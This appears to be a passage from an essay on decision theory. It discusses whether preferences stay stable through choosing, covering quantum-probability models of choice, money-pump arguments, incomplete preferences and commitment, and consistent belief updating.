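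The classical model in which some people repeat their first answer has four parameters (three starting percentages and the rate of repetition). It is more flexible than the single-arrow model, but it fits the Clinton–Gore poll much better. A quantum-style model with more dimensions could also fit better, but it would need more parameters, and it would still have to satisfy the QQ equality if it used projections.

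The complaint is fairer when researchers use the same data to choose a model's parameters and to judge its fit. Haven and Khrennikova (2018), in *A quantum-probabilistic paradigm*, studied how a previous gain or loss affects people's willingness to invest. If a gain and a loss are the only possibilities, the standard law of total probability requires that

P(invest) = P(gain) × P(invest | gain) + P(loss) × P(invest | loss).

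Haven and Khrennikova found violations of this rule and explained them with interference. They reconstructed people's states from the observed percentages and note that researchers usually choose the number of dimensions based on the data too.

With complex coordinates, a single interference term can fit almost automatically. Let p be the probability of a choice made directly, and let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of reaching it through each answer to an earlier question. The model chooses an angle φ so that

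cos φ = (p − p₁ − p₂) / (2√(p₁p₂)).

In the experiment with pictures of faces, these probabilities were 0.69, 0.07 and 0.52, which give an angle of about 75 degrees. With this angle the model reproduces the result exactly, but it would have done so for any result within the limits, so an exact fit to one gap is little evidence for the model.

Classical theories can be flexible too. Haven and Khrennikova point out that prospect theory depends on the reference point from which a person measures gains and losses, and that this point is hard to identify. Some people may combine an earlier gain with the current gamble, while others keep the two separate. The theory of chosen preferences lets a researcher propose new worldviews, and completion does not predict which way a person will fill a gap in their preferences.

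To compare the models fairly, researchers could fit each one to some of a person's choices and use it to predict the rest. Yang's θ, for example, should predict how the same worker's beliefs change after a different decision. In a poll, researchers could fit the models to answers to two questions, A and B, asked in both orders, and then predict how people answer when asked A, then B, then A again. The single-arrow and repetition models make very different predictions here without needing another parameter.

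## Whether a rational chooser should stay the same

Someone could accept that choosing changes real shoppers but still think it would not change a perfectly rational one. Herlitz (2019), in *Stable and unstable choices*, proposes a condition that seems to support this view. An option is maximal if nothing else on the menu beats it. Herlitz argues that it is irrational to accept a decision method under which choosing a maximal option can make it stop being maximal. His example, quoted in *Anders Herlitz on unstable choices* (2020), adapts a joke retold by the philosopher Larry Temkin. In an ice-cream parlour, John wants strawberry until he chooses it, and then he wants chocolate. Once he has chosen chocolate, he wants strawberry again.

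John is not partially stable, because he would give a different answer if he were asked again immediately. A partially stable shopper who picks the Toshiba is certain to pick it again from the same menu, so her choice does not undermine itself. Herlitz's condition therefore counts against some unstable choosers, but it doesn't require complete stability.

### Leading a chooser through bad trades

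The best-known argument for a stricter requirement is the money pump, which goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in the 1920s. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a new professor in 1955 with three possible contracts. He prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But he prefers the assistant post to the full professorship, because the difference in pay is larger. The dean lets him trade his full professorship for the assistant post, then for the associate post, then for the full professorship again, and takes a $20 bribe each time. The professor ends up with his original contract and $60 less.

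If he knows all three offers in advance, he can avoid this. He can see that he would accept the last exchange, so accepting the second would return him to his first contract with less money. He therefore stops at the assistant post. In Gustafsson's improved version, he loses money even with this foresight. The dean first offers to leave him alone for $20. If the professor refuses, the dean will offer the associate post, and if he refuses that too, the assistant post. He would accept the assistant post at the last step, so he would take the associate post at the second step to avoid it. He likes the associate post less than keeping his full professorship and losing $20, so he pays the dean at the start. He could have kept his contract without paying by refusing every offer.

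The professor's preferences are completely stable, though. They form a cycle, but no choice changes them, and Gustafsson holds preferences constant throughout. The argument is against cyclic rankings, so we need a different example to test a ranking that shifts.

Suppose the shopper is like John. Whenever she chooses one laptop, the other becomes worth £20 more to her. After choosing the Toshiba, she pays a dealer £10 to swap it for the Compaq. She then pays another £10 to swap back, and has lost £20. If she foresees the shift, she refuses the first swap and loses nothing.

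A cleverer dealer offers her two ways to get the Compaq. She can swap for nothing, but he will then offer to swap back for £10, or she can pay £5 for a swap with no returns.

| Plan | Result | Value to her now, compared with keeping the Toshiba |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the Toshiba | Toshiba | £0 |
| Swap for nothing, then swap back | Toshiba, £10 poorer | −£10 |
| Pay for a swap with no returns | Compaq, £5 poorer | £15 |
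| Swap for nothing and keep the Compaq | Compaq | £20 |

She likes the last plan best but knows she would not carry it out, so she pays the £5. The same foresight that protects her from the first dealer leads her to lose money to the second. Both now and later, she ranks the Compaq above the Compaq with a £5 loss, so she has done worse than she could have by either ranking.

A partially stable shopper is harder to exploit, because the dealer must first ask her an incompatible question. In the earlier example, someone who had picked the Compaq over the Dell was equally likely to pick either after saying whether a laptop is a tool or a luxury. If her current favourite is always worth £20 more to her, a dealer who asks this question and then offers to swap laptops for £10 will succeed half the time, earning an average of £5 each time he asks. She can protect herself by refusing to answer, but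 she might also pay him not to ask.

These losses show that instability can be expensive, but it is less clear whether they show that it is irrational. The professor's ranking is faulty at every moment, while the shopper has a sensible ranking before each choice and a different sensible ranking after it. Two people with different tastes can also lose money by undoing each other's decisions, and we would not conclude that either has irrational tastes. The argument needs a further premise, that a person's earlier and later preferences should fit together as if they belonged to a single plan, which is close to what a defender of complete stability is trying to prove.

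The losses also depend on the dealer facing little competition. In *Safety in Markets*, Yariv and Laibson (2004) prove that trades which leave someone strictly worse off are almost always impossible in competitive markets without transaction costs. With such costs, they find these trades plausible only when people misjudge their own future behaviour. In a later version of the paper, Laibson and Yariv (2007) add that competition protects consumers whom a monopolist could exploit. For example, a rival shop could offer the no-returns swap for less than £5. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* reaches a similar conclusion for consumers whose tastes change but who satisfy a condition called effective consistency.

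The shopper could also escape the pump by adopting the plan of keeping the Compaq and, in doing so, coming to prefer keeping it. Gustafsson replies that if she has to change her preferences to escape exploitation, the original ones still seem irrational. He adds that changing them is an option the dealer's original offer did not include, and that it might have its own drawbacks. This is a good answer for someone with a cyclic ranking, but it does not show that the rational response to a bad set of preferences is to keep them.

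### When the way of choosing matters

The economist Amartya Sen, in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), gives a reason why a rational person's choices might look unstable. A guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host led her to the most comfortable chair. If she has to choose for herself, she takes a worse one, because she does not want to be the person who rushes for the best seat. She cares partly about how she came to sit there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen had argued earlier that people choose based on commitments, such as traditions and moral maxims, as well as concern for their own welfare.

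The guest's ranking can stay the same. She prefers the best chair to a worse one if her host offers it to her, but prefers a worse chair if she would have to grab the best one. An observer who records only which chair she takes will wrongly conclude that her preferences reversed.

We could defend John in the same way by saying that he ranks "strawberry that I have already chosen" below chocolate, but if every such distinction were allowed, no sequence of choices could count as irrational. Gustafsson therefore allows us to treat two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference. Courtesy gives the guest a reason to care how she got the chair, but John has no obvious reason to mind having chosen strawberry. Sen's argument thus defends many people who are wrongly accused of instability, but it does not support a preference that really does change for no reason.

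### Options that stay unranked

Other critics of the classical picture reject completeness but keep stability. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, discusses people's tendency to keep what they have. Suppose a shopper who owns a Toshiba laptop won't exchange it for a Compaq with a £5 voucher, but would also have refused the opposite exchange if she had owned the Compaq. Behavioural economists usually say that owning a laptop changes her preferences, which amounts to treating her as a different agent for each thing she might own. Mandler objects that this makes many properties of preferences untestable and makes it impossible to judge whether a decision left her better or worse off.

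On his alternative, she has never ranked the two laptops and keeps whichever she has. Her preferences are incomplete but unchanging, her behaviour is consistent with self-interest, and there is no reason to expect her to stop behaving this way over time. Handfield also argues, in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, that rational agents might regard some options as incommensurate in value and reasonably stay with the status quo.

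Refusing to swap between options she cannot rank can keep the shopper from losing money through a series of swaps. Suppose she owns a Toshiba with a £5 voucher. She swaps it for a Compaq, which she cannot rank against it, and then swaps the Compaq for a Toshiba without a voucher, which she cannot rank against the Compaq either. Neither swap went against her preferences, but she has lost £5. The same habit can also stop her from gaining. If she starts with the plain Toshiba and can get the one with the voucher only by first swapping for the Compaq, she will never make the first swap.

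Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable incomplete preferences*, proposes a rule that avoids both problems. The chooser considers whole plans and may follow any acceptable plan, unless an earlier alternative was better. In the first case, she may keep the Toshiba and voucher or swap them for the Compaq and stop there. She may not go on to the plain Toshiba, because she could have had the same laptop with a voucher. In the second case, she may keep going until she has the voucher. Petersen proves that someone who follows this rule never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, as long as she knows what choices she faces. The proofs extend to uncertain situations, but they assume that her preferences stay the same throughout, so this defence of incomplete preferences relies on a form of complete stability.

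Gustafsson would object that the voucher is a sunk cost. He thinks a rational choice should depend only on the options still available, and once she has the Compaq, she can no longer get the Toshiba with the voucher. Petersen's rule violates this principle, but the drawback is small because the rule only decides between options she doesn't rank and never requires her to take one she likes less.

Petersen argues that if no new options appear, the chooser won't end up with a complete ranking, however long she follows the rule. For example, a hungry and thirsty mule may be unable to compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it sets off towards the water, we can predict where it will end up, but it has not come to prefer water to hay. If offered both again, it might go for the hay.

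Unexpected offers are different. Suppose the shopper chooses a Compaq over a Toshiba with a voucher, and the dealer then surprises her by offering a plain Toshiba for the Compaq. To avoid ending up with something worse than the Toshiba and voucher she turned down, she has to refuse. She will therefore reliably keep the Compaq over the plain Toshiba, although she has never ranked them. Petersen shows that this effect is limited if her options fall into groups and she can rank options within a group but not across groups. The best options in each group then always remain open, so she could still choose either the Compaq or the Toshiba with a voucher.

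John Wentworth, commenting on the article, objects that once she has picked a plan, she behaves as though she had a complete ranking that favoured it. Petersen replies that her behaviour on one path does not show which other paths she would have accepted. An observer faces the same problem here as with a forced choice. Danan (2005) points out in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* that someone with a complete ranking could have picked whatever an undecided person picks.

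Petersen's mule also shows how this kind of incompleteness differs from partial stability. Someone choosing between unranked options can choose differently the next time, even immediately, but choosing settles an indeterminate preference. Gustafsson defines a gap in someone's preferences by how she would rank the options if she compared them, so a real gap for him is one that comparison would not close. Comparison would settle an indeterminate preference, but there is no fact beforehand about which way, so such a preference does not fit this definition well. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, he discusses a choice between careers as a clarinettist and a lawyer, and argues that the money-pump argument for transitivity depends on whether such preferences are incomplete or indeterminate.

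Giving up completeness may mean giving up other requirements on rational preferences too. *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects* (2022) suggests that if rational preferences can be incomplete, some framing effects can be rational. In the data of *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), incompleteness and intransitivity occur together. The paper cites Mandler (2005) to show that preferences with both features are coherent in principle, but notes that nobody has yet put them into the standard form of theories of risk or tested them in that form.

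### Committing to an option

The mule picks arbitrarily and is the same afterwards. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that people can do better. In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (2013) and other work, she considers choices in which a person's existing reasons favour neither option, as may be true for the clarinettist who could be a lawyer. By committing herself to music, the clarinettist can give herself a new reason to pursue it. It is then rational for her to turn down a law career that she had no reason to reject before, perhaps even one with a slightly higher salary.

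If Chang is right, making a decision can change a rational chooser, and her later loyalty to that decision is not a bias. Chang holds that a commitment can create new reasons only when the other reasons don't settle the choice, so people can't justify a clearly worse career by committing to it. She also distinguishes committing to an option from drifting into it, so choosing an option does not by itself create a reason for it. Someone who became a lawyer because her parents expected it may have gained no new reason to be one.

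Gustafsson denies that having adopted a plan is in itself a reason to stick to it. On his view, the musician should consider only the reasons she has now. But some of those reasons may depend on the life she has made her own, and it would be odd to advise her to weigh the two careers afresh every morning.

Chang's view offers only limited support for partial stability. Both allow a choice to settle something that was open. But a partially stable shopper can lose an earlier preference by answering an incompatible question, without learning anything new, and a preference lost that easily is not much of a commitment.

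### Updating beliefs consistently

A formal argument also connects rationality with minimal disturbance. In *Dynamic consistency of expected utility under non-classical (quantum) uncertainty*, Danilov, Lambert-Mogiliansky and Vergopoulos ask how someone who bets on the results of measurements that may be incompatible should revise her beliefs when she learns one result. She might, for example, be betting on another person's choices when that person's preferences are indeterminate.

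They require that her tastes for the prizes stay the same and that her preferences between bets be consistent before and after the news. For example, suppose two bets on tomorrow's football match both pay nothing if it rains. If she prefers the first bet today, consistency requires that she still prefer it when she learns that the day is dry.

In ordinary probability theory, this kind of consistency is the main justification for Bayes' rule. Danilov and colleagues prove that in their setting it holds if and only if she uses the projection rule. Let D represent her beliefs, and let P be the projection onto the subspace for what she has learned. Her new beliefs must be

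PDP / Tr(PDP),

where Tr(PDP) is the probability she had given to the news, which must be above zero. When a single arrow represents her beliefs, this is the projection described earlier.

The same bettor can violate a dynamic version of Leonard Savage's Sure-Thing Principle. Savage, a statistician, described a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Democrats would win an election, and also if he knew the Republicans would. Savage concluded that the businessman should buy it without waiting for the result.

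Suppose a shopper has just picked the Compaq over the Dell. One ticket pays £100 if she picks the Compaq next time, and another pays £100 if she picks the Dell. The first is worth £100 and the second is worth nothing. But if someone asks the shopper the tool question first, each ticket is worth £50, whichever answer she gives. The bettor strictly prefers the first ticket now, yet she would be indifferent between the two whichever answer she learned. Once she knows that someone has asked the question, she values both tickets at £50, even if she doesn't hear the answer.

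This is reasonable. Savage's businessman can ignore the order of events because hearing the election result does not change the property. The tool question changes the shopper, and so changes what the bettor is betting on. A bet on how a coin has landed in a closed box would likewise lose value if the box could be examined only by shaking it. Danilov and colleagues prove that the value of a bet can differ from the average of its later values only if the measurement is compatible with neither the bet nor the bettor's beliefs.

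The theorem therefore answers one charge against the projection rule, that it must make people inconsistent, but it is less clear how much independent support the theorem gives the rule. To state their consistency condition, Danilov and colleagues need to define the part of a bet that remains relevant after the news. They admit that they do not know how to do this directly for incompatible measurements, so they represent a bet by an operator A and restrict it to PAP, which already applies the projection P on both sides. Someone who doubts that projection is the right way to handle news could doubt this definition too.

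The result also concerns beliefs about lotteries, not preferences between laptops. It assumes that the bettor's tastes for prizes do not change, which is complete stability of preferences, the original subject of this dispute. The bettor can use it to revise her expectations about an indeterminate shopper, but it is not a reason for the shopper to be indeterminate, or to settle as little as possible when she chooses.

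Even for beliefs, the defence works better in some cases than in others. In a 1998 experiment, two groups of doctors received the same physical examination and laboratory results in different orders, and reached significantly different conclusions about how likely a patient was to have a urinary tract infection. Danilov and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of evidence belong to incompatible perspectives in a doctor's mind, and that a doctor who updates by projection is still consistent. But the bettor was excused because the question altered what she was betting on, and that reason does not apply here, since the order in which a doctor reads the results does not change whether the patient has an infection.

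### Near-ties and large differences

These arguments are compatible with a modest position that Alfano (2012) defends in *Wilde heuristics and Rum Tum Tuggers*. Preferences may be unstable and indeterminate when options are similar, but they are nearly stable and determinate when the options differ enough. In one of his models, indifference can be intransitive. A shopper might be indifferent between a laptop worth £500 to her and one worth £515, and between the £515 laptop and one worth £530, but still prefer the £530 laptop to the £500 one.

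Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment with repeated lotteries fits this well, because students varied their answers far more often on hard questions than on easy ones. This kind of stability would also limit how much someone could lose to a money pump. A shopper who wavers between a Toshiba and a Compaq might pay £10 to swap them, but she consistently prefers her own Toshiba to the same Toshiba with £100 less. If she remembers where she started, that preference is enough to make her stop trading long before she has lost £100.

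An economist who studies people choosing between a good salary and a poor one can assume complete stability without much risk, but should be more careful when the choice is between two similar snacks. People can also find neither option better when the options are very different, such as careers in music and law. Their preferences may then be as unsettled as they are between the snacks, even though far more depends on the choice.
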